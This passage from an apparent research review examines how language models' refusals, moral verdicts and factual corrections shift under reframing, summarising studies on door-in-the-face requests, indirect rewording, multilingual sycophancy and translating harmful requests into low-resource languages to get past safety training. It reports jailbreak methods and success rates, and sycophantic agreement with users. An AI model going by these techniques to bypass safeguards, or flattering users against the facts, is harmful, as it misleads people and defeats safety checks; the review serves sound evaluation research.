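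Loss of intent explains part of the difference. It fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused fewer of the indirect questions than of the originals (62% against 71%) but still gave fewer unsafe answers, as would happen if softened questions got harmless replies. DeepSeek-V3 refused more of the indirect questions (86% against 77%), so the indirect wording seems to have made this model more likely to refuse. Testing both sets of rewrites on both groups of models, with one judge and equal numbers of attempts, would show whether that reflects broader safety training or only different sentences.

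## Moral judgements and opinions under changed framing

Language models also judge people's conduct, give opinions and respond to false claims. Developers train this behaviour too, and it could be steadier than refusal. It is harder to test because many of the questions involved have no agreed right answer. Researchers therefore often check whether answers stay the same when the framing changes, but frequent changes are a bad sign only if the new framing should not have affected the answer.

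### When a changed answer is a fault

Suppose someone describes a quarrel with their sister and asks who was in the wrong. If they add that the weather was warm that day, the verdict should stay the same. But a harsher verdict may be right if they add that they have lost their temper with her several times before, because that is evidence about their conduct.

Changing the framing can also change the question. A model can say that someone was partly at fault in a quarrel but not "an asshole" without contradicting itself. Framing can affect how the user could use the answer, too. An explanation of why phishing emails work is less useful to a fraudster than a finished phishing email.

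When a model answers two versions of a prompt differently, the change is a fault if nobody could defend it by pointing to a difference in the facts, the evidence, the question or the use of the answer. Several of the framings in the experiments below are hard to classify by this test, which makes the experiments' headline figures harder to interpret.

### Verdicts on everyday quarrels

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was to blame. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four other models judged every version, which gave about 129,000 judgements. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or answer that the post gave too little information.

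Three of the rewrites were surface edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Two changed the point of view. One of these retold the story in the third person, and the other kept the first person but removed all references to the forum. The other six added a persuasion cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and found that all kept the core conflict. The table compares the flip rates with a noise floor, which is the share of posts on which three runs of the original prompt did not all produce the same judgement.

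| Model | Surface edits | Changed point of view | Persuasion cues | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| All models | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond noise, since the 7.5% flip rate lies within the range of the four noise floors, about 4% to 13%. But for GPT-4.1, the flip rate from surface edits was nearly twice the model's own noise floor. The floor also overstates the noise in this comparison, because it counts a post if any of three runs differs, while the flip rate compares one new answer with the majority of those three. When a model's answers vary between two verdicts, one more run of the same prompt would differ from the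 majority only a third to two-thirds as often as the three runs disagree. Surface edits therefore probably have a small effect of their own.

The point-of-view result is much larger, but the experiment also changed the wording of the prompt. For the original posts, the prompt asked whether the writer was "the asshole" and offered the forum's own labels. For the first-person rewrites, the prompt and its labels referred to being in the wrong or at fault. For the third-person rewrites, the prompt kept the word "asshole" in the question but used labels that referred to fault. The change in wording matters most for the first-person rewrites, which flipped 21.3% of verdicts even though the narrator was still telling their own story. The third-person rewrites flipped 27.3%.

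In a separate test, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed only the prompt, using 100 unaltered posts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, with slightly shorter label definitions, changed 22.5%. The sample contained equal numbers of the four main verdicts and so overrepresented the unstable ones, so these rates are not directly comparable with the 24.3%. Still, a change of prompt could account for much of the point-of-view effect.

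The third-person version might also deserve a different verdict. A first-person narrator has an interest in looking good, while a neutral third-person account reads like a witness's report, so a careful reader could trust the two to different degrees. The paper acknowledges that such rewrites can change how intentions and social distance come across.

Some of the persuasion cues also provide relevant evidence. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence of a pattern, and other people's opinions are weak evidence. Cues that others blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Statements of innocence were meant to lower that share but raised it by 1.9 points. In one post, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. When a rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything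 wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. The facts of the quarrel were the same, although one could argue that his certainty is evidence of his attitude.

The answers changed most when the prompt didn't ask for a verdict label. When the models received only the post, the share of replies that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% of replies gave no verdict. The exact figures are doubtful because a judge model sorted these free-form replies into the five categories, and it agreed with each of two human raters only about half the time. Still, the large fall in blame suggests that people who just tell a model their story get a much gentler response than models give in the labelled tests.

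### Why near-ties flip

Instability was far from even across verdicts. Across the 11 rewrites, verdicts that no one was at fault flipped 54.0% of the time and verdicts that everyone was at fault 50.6%. The rate was 29.8% when the model had blamed the narrator and only 8.9% when it had blamed the other party. (Elsewhere the paper gives 30.2% for the no-fault verdicts.)

This is probably because many of these cases were close calls. Suppose a model gives "no one at fault" a probability of 52% and "narrator at fault" 48%. A change of wording that shifts three percentage points from the first to the second reverses the most likely verdict. If the split were 95% to 5%, the same shift would leave that verdict unchanged.

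To test this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the original prompt 15 times on 200 posts and measured how widely the verdicts spread, using normalised entropy:

NE = −(1 / log 5) × Σ p log p

Here p is the share of runs that gave each of the five verdicts. NE is 0 if every run agrees and 1 if the runs divide evenly among all five verdicts. A split of ten runs to five between two verdicts gives about 0.40. The researchers calculated NE from 14 of the runs and measured flips against the remaining one, so the same answers did not enter both measures. The predicted chance of a flip was 15% to 25% at an NE of 0.05, depending on the model, and 35% to 55% at 0.40. The correlation between NE and flips was positive for every model but modest, at 0.23 to 0.49 in the results section, though the abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71. Cases where the runs were already divided therefore explain part of the instability.

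How common a verdict is also affects how often it flips. The models blamed the other party in 55.6% of the original posts, and most flips were to that verdict. Only posts that had first received a rarer verdict could flip in that direction.

If a case is nearly tied, either verdict may be defensible, so a flip between them is a smaller error than answering a harmful request. But the user sees only one verdict, with no sign that it was close. Which verdict they see also matters, since 58% of the flips changed whether the narrator was to blame at all.

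Extended reasoning hardly made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more consistent. It gave the same verdict under three versions of the prompt on 67.8% of posts without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may differ for current systems.

### An earlier refusal in the same conversation

People sometimes agree to a small request more readily if they have just refused a large one. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique. In the original field experiment by Cialdini and colleagues (1975), it raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested the technique on nine production models in August 2026.

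Each of the 60 test questions asked for one unflattering opinion about a type of institution, for example which advertising agency is most complacent about known problems. Each question also had a larger version, which in this example asked the model to rank every agency, call the ranking objectively correct and describe anyone who disagreed as a fool or brainwashed. Each model received the test question under four conditions: on its own, after a harmless factual question on the same subject, after a large request on an unrelated subject, and after the larger version of the same question. The test used ten conversations per question and condition. A reply counted as compliant only if two judge models from other companies both classified it that way.

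| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After an unrelated large request | After the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
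| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% |

The figures for unrelated requests come from a separate set of conversations. In that set, the rates for direct questions were within about two points of those above.

The technique worked on four of the five Anthropic models. It backfired on the fifth, Haiku 4.5, and on GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had no clear effect on the other two models. All nine models complied more often after a larger version of the same request than after an unrelated request, although for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro the difference could be chance. Stepping down from a larger request therefore seems to increase compliance in itself. After the unrelated request, compliance rose in Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, showed no clear change in Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and fell in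 the other five.

Both judges scored Opus 5's reply to the large request as an outright refusal in only 57.5% of conversations. After those refusals, it answered the small question 42.3% of the time. It answered the questions in these conversations less often when asked directly, and Jordan still found a gain of 27 to 34 points over asking the same questions directly, depending on how the questions were weighted.

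Jordan also kept only questions that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four attempts, so they lie near the limit of what Opus 5 will answer, but not necessarily near the other models' limits. He measured the direct rate again after choosing the questions, so the selection did not inflate the gain. The selection also does not explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a similar direct rate, moved in the opposite direction. But the experiment cannot show how the other models would respond to questions near their own limits.

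Asking a harmless question about what services advertising agencies offer, before asking for the name of a complacent one, lowered compliance in all nine models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Haiku 4.5 almost stopped answering. This is the clearest case of irrelevant framing, because the first question has no bearing on whether a model should answer the second. A harmless opening question did not have this effect on requests from public safety tests.

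A refused request is harder to dismiss as irrelevant. Jordan suggests that models try to stay consistent with the reason they gave for refusing. A model that has declined to present a ranking as objective can still offer a personal opinion, but one that has declined to write something harmful would contradict itself by writing a shorter version. This explanation rests only on the models' replies. It would not justify refusing the direct questions, which already asked only for an opinion.

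These results concern consistency more than safety, because an opinion about an advertising agency is not dangerous. The technique produced no significant gain for any of the six models on requests that the models had sometimes refused in public safety tests. The estimate for Opus 5 was a fall of 13 points, based on only 30 requests.

### Asking for an explanation instead of usable content

Most of those safety-test refusals concerned requests for content someone could use directly, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model had refused such a request in some attempts and answered it in others. A language model rewrote each request to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the 265 rewrites in every attempt. If the rewriting had made no difference, the expected number would have been about 29.

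The rewrite changed what the user would receive, so a study that counted it as a change of wording would make the model look extremely fragile. Many people have good reasons to learn how a fraud works, and someone who has read an explanation would still have to do most of the work of committing one. It is sensible for a model to explain the fraud but decline to write the fraudulent message. The past-tense requests in the previous section are different, because the judge there counted a success only when the answer itself was unsafe.

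The experiment does not prove that the models drew this distinction for the right reason. The judges checked whether a reply supplied the explanation, but not whether that explanation contained the details the model had previously withheld. Jordan also notes that the experiment had no control in which the request was reworded but still asked for the usable content. If such rewording also removed most refusals, the models would be responding to the wording. The requests were also mild, because he left out the most harmful group and many of the rest came from tests of over-refusal. The models may have been wrong to refuse some of them in the first place.

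### Agreeing with the user in other languages

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it in six open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters, across 38 languages. Each prompt stated an opinion and invited agreement. In one example, the user plans to evade taxes and asks whether the model agrees that taxation is theft.

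The models did not write replies. Shah and colleagues gave them two fixed answers, one agreeing and one declining to agree, and calculated which was more probable. Since longer texts are less probable, they used the average log-probability per token:

S = (1/N) × Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

A model counted as sycophantic on a prompt if the agreeing answer had the higher S. This forced choice works even in languages that a model writes too poorly for anyone to judge its replies. The table groups the languages by how much training text exists for them. The last group is Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia.

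| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 languages with the least data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Sarvam-M, which its developers built for Indian languages, was no more sycophantic in the low-resource languages, most of which are Indian, than in the high-resource ones. That suggests training data matters more than anything inherent in the languages. The gap between the two groups was about as large for dangerous subjects as for harmless ones. Qwen 2.5 7B's sycophancy rate was higher in the low-resource languages by 19.8 points on subjects such as illegal activity and by 18.2 points on neutral ones.

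Shah and colleagues describe the result as a collapse of alignment in which models side with harmful opinions. But with two options, a model choosing at random would score 50%, and four of the six averages in the last column lie within eight points of that, so the models may be unable to tell the two answers apart in these languages. Random choice cannot explain the worst cases, where several models preferred the agreeing answer on dangerous subjects more than 70% of the time. However, in the paper's English examples, the agreeing answer repeats more of the user's words, so a weak model that favours words it has just read would also look sycophantic. Either way, the models' training against agreement has not carried over, but a failure to understand the prompt would need a different remedy from sycophancy.

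### Correcting false premises

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) looks at full replies, which are closer to what a user sees. It tests seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with false statements from a multilingual exam benchmark. In some prompts, the user asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, a student asked for related search terms, or a professor asked for academic papers. The prompts were in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba.

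The models disputed the false statement in 65.3% of replies to the students and professors. Most models disputed it less often when helping these users with research than when a user asked them to check it. When the models did object, usually fewer than half of the replies said outright that the statement was wrong. Others, for example, called it an oversimplification. Across all models, 29.4% of replies to students and professors mixed objections with affirmation, compared with 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

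The models also objected less to a statement when it was attributed to a textbook rather than a friend. A textbook is more likely to be right, so some deference is reasonable when a model is unsure, but deference is hard to defend if the model rejects the same statement when asked about it directly.

In a study of whether the objections worked, 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of five false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Even after explicit refutation, English speakers rated the statements inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, compared with 28.7% after indirect objections. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that first affirmed the statement and then objected indirectly had a significant effect. The replies averaged 47 lines, with the objection in only two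 or three of those lines, so a scorer may record an objection that many readers missed. The participants were paid online workers, who may read differently from students.

Results also differ between languages. In Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, most replies that objected did so only indirectly, which could reflect either politeness conventions or weaker ability. *Pushback in a Haystack* cites a 2025 study by Palnitkar and colleagues in which models corrected false health claims more often in Hindi than in English, whereas the forced-choice results would suggest the opposite. The two studies used different subjects and measures, so it is unclear whether models are generally more sycophantic outside English.

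## Experiments that translate the same request

A good translation preserves the request, so a model that refuses it in English should also refuse it in Swahili. But translation changes every word, and the model may understand the second language poorly. As in the sycophancy test across 38 languages, a worse result can mean either that safety training did not carry over or that the model did not understand the prompt.

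Mismatched generalisation is most likely in low-resource languages, where a model may have learned enough of the language to answer a request but been trained on few or no refusals in it.

### First results on GPT-4 and ChatGPT

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful requests from the public test set AdvBench and sent them to GPT-4. Fewer than 1% of the requests succeeded in English, compared with nearly half in Zulu or Scots Gaelic. No high- or medium-resource language reached 15%. Hmong and Guarani had lower success rates than Zulu, largely because GPT-4 gave many more unclear answers in those two languages.

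The paper's best-known figure, 79%, comes from combining the low-resource languages and counting a request as successful if any one of its translations works. Repeated attempts raise the success rate, since two independent attempts with a 50% chance each would have a 75% chance of at least one success. The figures of nearly 50% better describe the effect of a single translation.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful English requests into nine languages. The resulting test set, MultiJail, is still in use. They considered both people who get past the safety training by accident when writing in their own language and attackers who add an English instruction meant to defeat it. With the added instruction, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 80.92% of the time and GPT-4 40.71%. Both rates combine translation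 with a separate attack, so they do not measure the effect of translation alone.

Researchers disagreed about the cause. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, concluded that pretraining is the bottleneck, which would mean that a model learns too little of some languages for later safety training to work well in them. Another possibility is that the model represents the harm in a translated request, but that representation doesn't trigger a refusal.

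### Refusal rates in 23 languages

To tell these explanations apart, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, first measured how often three open models refused prompts in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The ten high-resource languages each make up more than 1% of it, the seven medium-resource languages between 0.1% and 1%, and the six low-resource languages (Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba) less than 0.1%. Each model responded once to 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each language. The table shows the share that each model refused.

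| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of language. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful prompts in Swahili, more than Llama refused in German (81.3%). Llama refused only 57.0% in Japanese, a high-resource language. The worst case was Qwen in Amharic, where it refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful prompts but also 39.8% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

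A judge model, GPT-4o mini, labelled the answers. When people checked 600 of its labels in the low-resource languages, they disagreed with 45, and in 32 of those the judge had wrongly labelled the answer a refusal. The true refusal rates in these languages are therefore probably somewhat lower than the table shows. The experiment did not measure how many of the answers that were not refusals would have helped an attacker.

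### Measuring harmfulness inside the model

While a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Aziz and colleagues looked for a harmfulness direction, which is a direction in these activations along which harmful and harmless prompts separate. They computed it in three steps:

1. Run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and record the activations at the last token of each prompt, in one middle layer.
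2. Average the activations over the harmful prompts to get μ_H, and over the harmless prompts to get μ_N.
3. Subtract the second average from the first and scale the result to length 1.

In symbols, the direction v and the harmfulness score s of a prompt x with activations h(x) are

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

s(x) = h(x) · v

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose the activations average (6, 7) for harmful prompts and (2, 4) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so dividing by the length gives v = (0.8, 0.6). The average harmful prompt then scores 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 7 = 9, and the average harmless prompt scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.

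The researchers computed the direction from only the ten high-resource languages, then used it to score prompts in the others. They measured how well the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 by chance. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above 0.5. In several cases, the scores separated the prompts well even though the model refused few of the harmful ones.

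In low-resource languages, harmful prompts still tended to score higher than harmless ones, but their average score was lower than in high-resource languages.

Suppose the model in the example refuses whenever the score is above 6.5, and individual scores vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1.5. In high-resource languages, it would refuse about 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. Suppose also that in a low-resource language the averages drop from 9 to 6 for harmful prompts and from 4 to 2 for harmless ones. The AUC is still high, at 0.97, but the model would refuse only 37% of harmful prompts. If the threshold for this language were 4, it would refuse 91% of harmful prompts and 9% of harmless ones.

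Two interventions suggest that the score affects refusal. When the researchers removed the direction from the activations, refusal of harmful prompts in high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. Adding the direction restored refusal in many low-resource cases, but this took a larger amount than in high-resource languages.

A downward shift cannot be the whole explanation, because in the example it makes refusals of harmless prompts rarer. In the experiment, these refusals rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to 9.8% in low-resource ones. Some responses counted as refusals may be failures to understand the prompt, or labelling errors.

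The meaning of the direction is also uncertain. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different public datasets, so part of the separation could reflect subject or style. Earlier researchers used the same difference of means to find the refusal direction, whose removal suppresses refusal. Since the models refused most harmful prompts in the high-resource languages, the direction may combine recognition of harm with the start of a refusal. A low score would then partly reflect the fact that the model was not about to refuse. The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports, but its abstract makes the safer claim that a complete lack of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures.

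### Recalibration and the failures it leaves

If the information is present but the scores are too low, a correction may need only a few examples in each language. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activations, using ten related directions instead of one, and set its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. Without changing the model's weights, they then added the harmfulness direction to its activations when the classifier labelled a prompt harmful, and removed that direction when it labelled the prompt harmless.

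In the low-resource languages, average refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless prompts rose from about 10% to 12.7%. The next table shows the difference between the two refusal rates, in percentage points. A higher number means the model better distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

| Model | Unmodified | Calibrated on high-resource languages only | With 64 examples in the target language |
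|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Qwen and Gemma improved considerably without any examples in the target language, but Llama got worse until it had them. Scores on a general knowledge test in four of the languages hardly changed. The researchers also adapted two existing methods to the same data. One left the average difference at 33.6 points, about the same as in the unmodified models, and the other made the models refuse more than half of the harmless prompts.

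The models still failed to refuse about a third of harmful prompts, for different reasons. For Gemma, the classifier had labelled 94% of the remaining failures harmless, so better calibration could help. For Qwen, the classifier had labelled 68% of them correctly, but the model answered even after the researchers added the direction. Llama's failures were split almost evenly between the two causes. In Amharic, the classifier caught 84% of the harmful prompts given to Qwen, yet Qwen refused only 32%, a gap that changing the classifier's threshold cannot close.

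The main test used machine translation, so the researchers also tried IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. The unmodified models refused only 6% to 16% of these prompts, and the correction raised this to 60–89%. The prompts include subtler harms, such as misleading information, which may partly explain the low initial refusal rates. The method requires access to a model's activations, so outsiders cannot apply it to a closed system. The results come from three fairly small models.

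### Models that are least safe in English

The results so far suggest that safety declines as a language becomes rarer in the training data. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found exceptions to this pattern. They tested 16 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on MultiJail's 315 requests in ten languages. Most models ran at four sampling settings, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, for a total of about 1.9 million responses. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%.

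A success rate alone does not show whether a model failed because it is generally unsafe, because it is weaker in that language or because the particular prompt was hard. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. Here the models are the pupils and the prompts are the questions. For model j, prompt i and language L, the probability of a safe answer is

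P(safe) = σ(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_j | How safe the model is overall |
| δ_jL | How much safer (or, if negative, less safe) this model is in the language than in English |
| β_i | How hard it is to answer the prompt safely in English |
| γ_L | How much harder the language makes prompts in general |
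| τ_iL | The extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
| α_i | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. With invented values of α = 2, θ = 1.5 and β = 0, the probability of a safe answer in English is σ(2 × 1.5) = σ(3), or 95%. If another language has δ = −0.2, γ = 0.3 and τ = 0.5, the bracket becomes 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5, and the probability falls to σ(2 × 0.5) = σ(1), or 73%.

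The data alone cannot fully separate γ from τ, since a language in which every prompt is harder could equally be described as one with a large τ for each prompt. The researchers therefore chose 40 prompts whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages and used them to fix the scale. In simulations modelled on their data, between 2.5% and 27% of the prompts chosen this way did vary in difficulty between languages, depending on how common varying prompts were overall. Estimates of τ for individual prompts are therefore less certain than the overall ranking of models.

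English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. Sixteen of these were configurations of xAI's Grok, four of a single DeepSeek model and two of Claude. Different settings of one model behave much alike, so there are fewer than 22 independent cases. When the researchers kept one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16 models.

The gap was large for Grok, whose configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. For configurations that did not reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. Grok might have seemed safer in Bengali because it failed to understand the requests, so the researchers used another model to check the answers for signs of misunderstanding. It found them in 2.2% of the answers, and correcting for them changed the rates by less than one percentage point. OpenAI's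 models often showed the expected pattern, with their highest rates of unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese.

On a second test set, XSafety, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. Eight Grok configurations had dropped out of this group and eight OpenAI configurations had joined it. The reversal therefore appears on more than one test set, but whether a particular model shows it can depend on the prompts. Zhang and colleagues have no confirmed explanation, but they suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently.

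The statistical model fills gaps in this dataset better than it predicts how a new developer's models will behave. When the researchers held out one language at a time, it predicted the results with an AUC of 0.875, while baselines that relied on language did no better than chance. When they held out a whole model family, its AUC was 0.834, lower than the 0.863 they got by simply looking up how the other models had done on the same prompt in the same language.

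### Government tests with human annotators

AI safety institutes and similar offices from eight countries and the European Union tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in January 2026, but the tests had finished by February 2025. A judge model labelled the answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and then speakers of each language did the same.

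The average share of acceptable answers was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other (the scores are not matched to model names). Results in every language were within about 10% to 15% of the English result. This difference is much smaller than the fall in refusal in the 23-language study, but the two measures are not equivalent, because the institutes' prompts included harmless ones and an answer could be acceptable without being a refusal.

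Overall, the French and English results differed by only about one point, but there were larger differences in opposite directions within categories. Both models did 8 to 10 points worse in French than in English on attempts to override their instructions, and 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy questions. In Japan's own runs, attempts to override the instructions succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, compared with 33% and 23% for the other model. In Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 points within a category of harm.

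The exercise mostly used one run per language and few annotators, so small differences could be noise. Its strongest contribution is the comparison between human and automatic labels, which differed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). On one Japanese dataset, people found 81 of the first model's 400 answers unacceptable, and the automatic judge caught only 41. For the second model, it caught 11 of 30. It never flagged an answer that people had accepted. A common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

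### Garbled answers that look like refusals

A model can also fail to help with a harmful request without declining it, because its answer is garbled, incomplete or off topic. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, call this incidental non-assistance.

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 harmful requests, replies to 30 with nonsense and gives usable harmful answers to the other 30. A scorer who counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal would report a refusal rate of 70%, while one who counts only the refusals would report 40%. The attack success rate is 30% in both cases. Nonsense is also fragile protection, because if a later version of the model wrote the language of the requests better without learning to refuse in it, some of the nonsense replies could become usable harmful answers.

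Azime and colleagues built a test set for ten African languages, with harmful and harmless prompts based on scenarios from the countries where those languages are spoken. The language model Grok 3 wrote the scenarios and prompts in English, and native speakers reviewed them and corrected the machine translations. A judge model then scored several systems' answers from 0 to 100 for safety and language quality. The table gives results for six of the systems.

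| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language quality, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.2 | 46.3 | 67.4 | 24.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9 | 47.1 | 53.7 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

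Safety and language quality mostly fell together, although GPT-5.6 Luna's safety score fell by only 2 points while its language quality fell by 13. The weakest models' language scores are so low that much of their output was probably of little use, whether or not they refused. The safety score measures how appropriately a model handled the prompt, not how often it refused.

Scoring problems also affect an earlier test in West African languages. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English but 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. Each rate comes from only 14 prompts, so a single answer changes it by about 7 percentage points. The scorer looked for English refusal phrases and would count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. It also treated answers of fewer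 than 20 words as likely refusals, so it could count a short compliant answer as a refusal.

The prompts differed in framing as well as language. The English ones were blunt requests, while the others placed the request inside a historical account, a role or a piece of folklore. The experiments with literary and scholarly disguises showed that such framings weaken refusal in English too. Faruna writes that Gemini also refused most English prompts with cultural framing, but gives no figures for that comparison. The drop from 90% therefore combines the effects of language and framing, and it was measured with an unreliable scorer.

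### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between models. On the same African-language test, the safety score fell by 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and by 44 for Llama 3.1 8B, which is two years older and probably far smaller. Size also seems to matter within the same generation, since the score fell by 19 points for Gemma 4 31B and by 36 for the smaller Gemma 4 E4B. The very large gaps come mostly from GPT-4 in 2023 and from small open models, so they are a poor guide to the strongest current systems. But Zhang and colleagues found large differences between developers in the same period, so newer models are not necessarily more consistent across languages.

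Testing the same models in different languages can lead to different conclusions. Aziz and colleagues reported a gap of 44 points, but it would have been 9 if they had stopped at medium-resource languages such as Thai and Hindi. Zhou and colleagues, who fully translated requests only into Chinese, found a significant increase in unsafe answers in just one of five commercial models. Results also vary among low-resource languages. Qwen refused 41.4% of harmful prompts in Sinhala but 4.4% in Amharic.

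Poor translations are a fairly small problem on average. Native speakers rated 945 of MultiJail's translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found notable or serious problems in 11%, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, the extra difficulty of a prompt in a given language. Errors mattered more for individual prompts. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", so answering it was not a safety failure. Even an accurate translation can weaken a prompt. Among 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values of τ, native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution.

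Judge models can make the gap between languages look larger or smaller, since their error rates can differ by language. For one Grok configuration, replacing the judge with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the measured rate of unsafe answers from 28.8% to 32.7%. That shift is too small to explain a twofold difference between English and Bengali, but it could easily change which language appears least safe when the rates are close.

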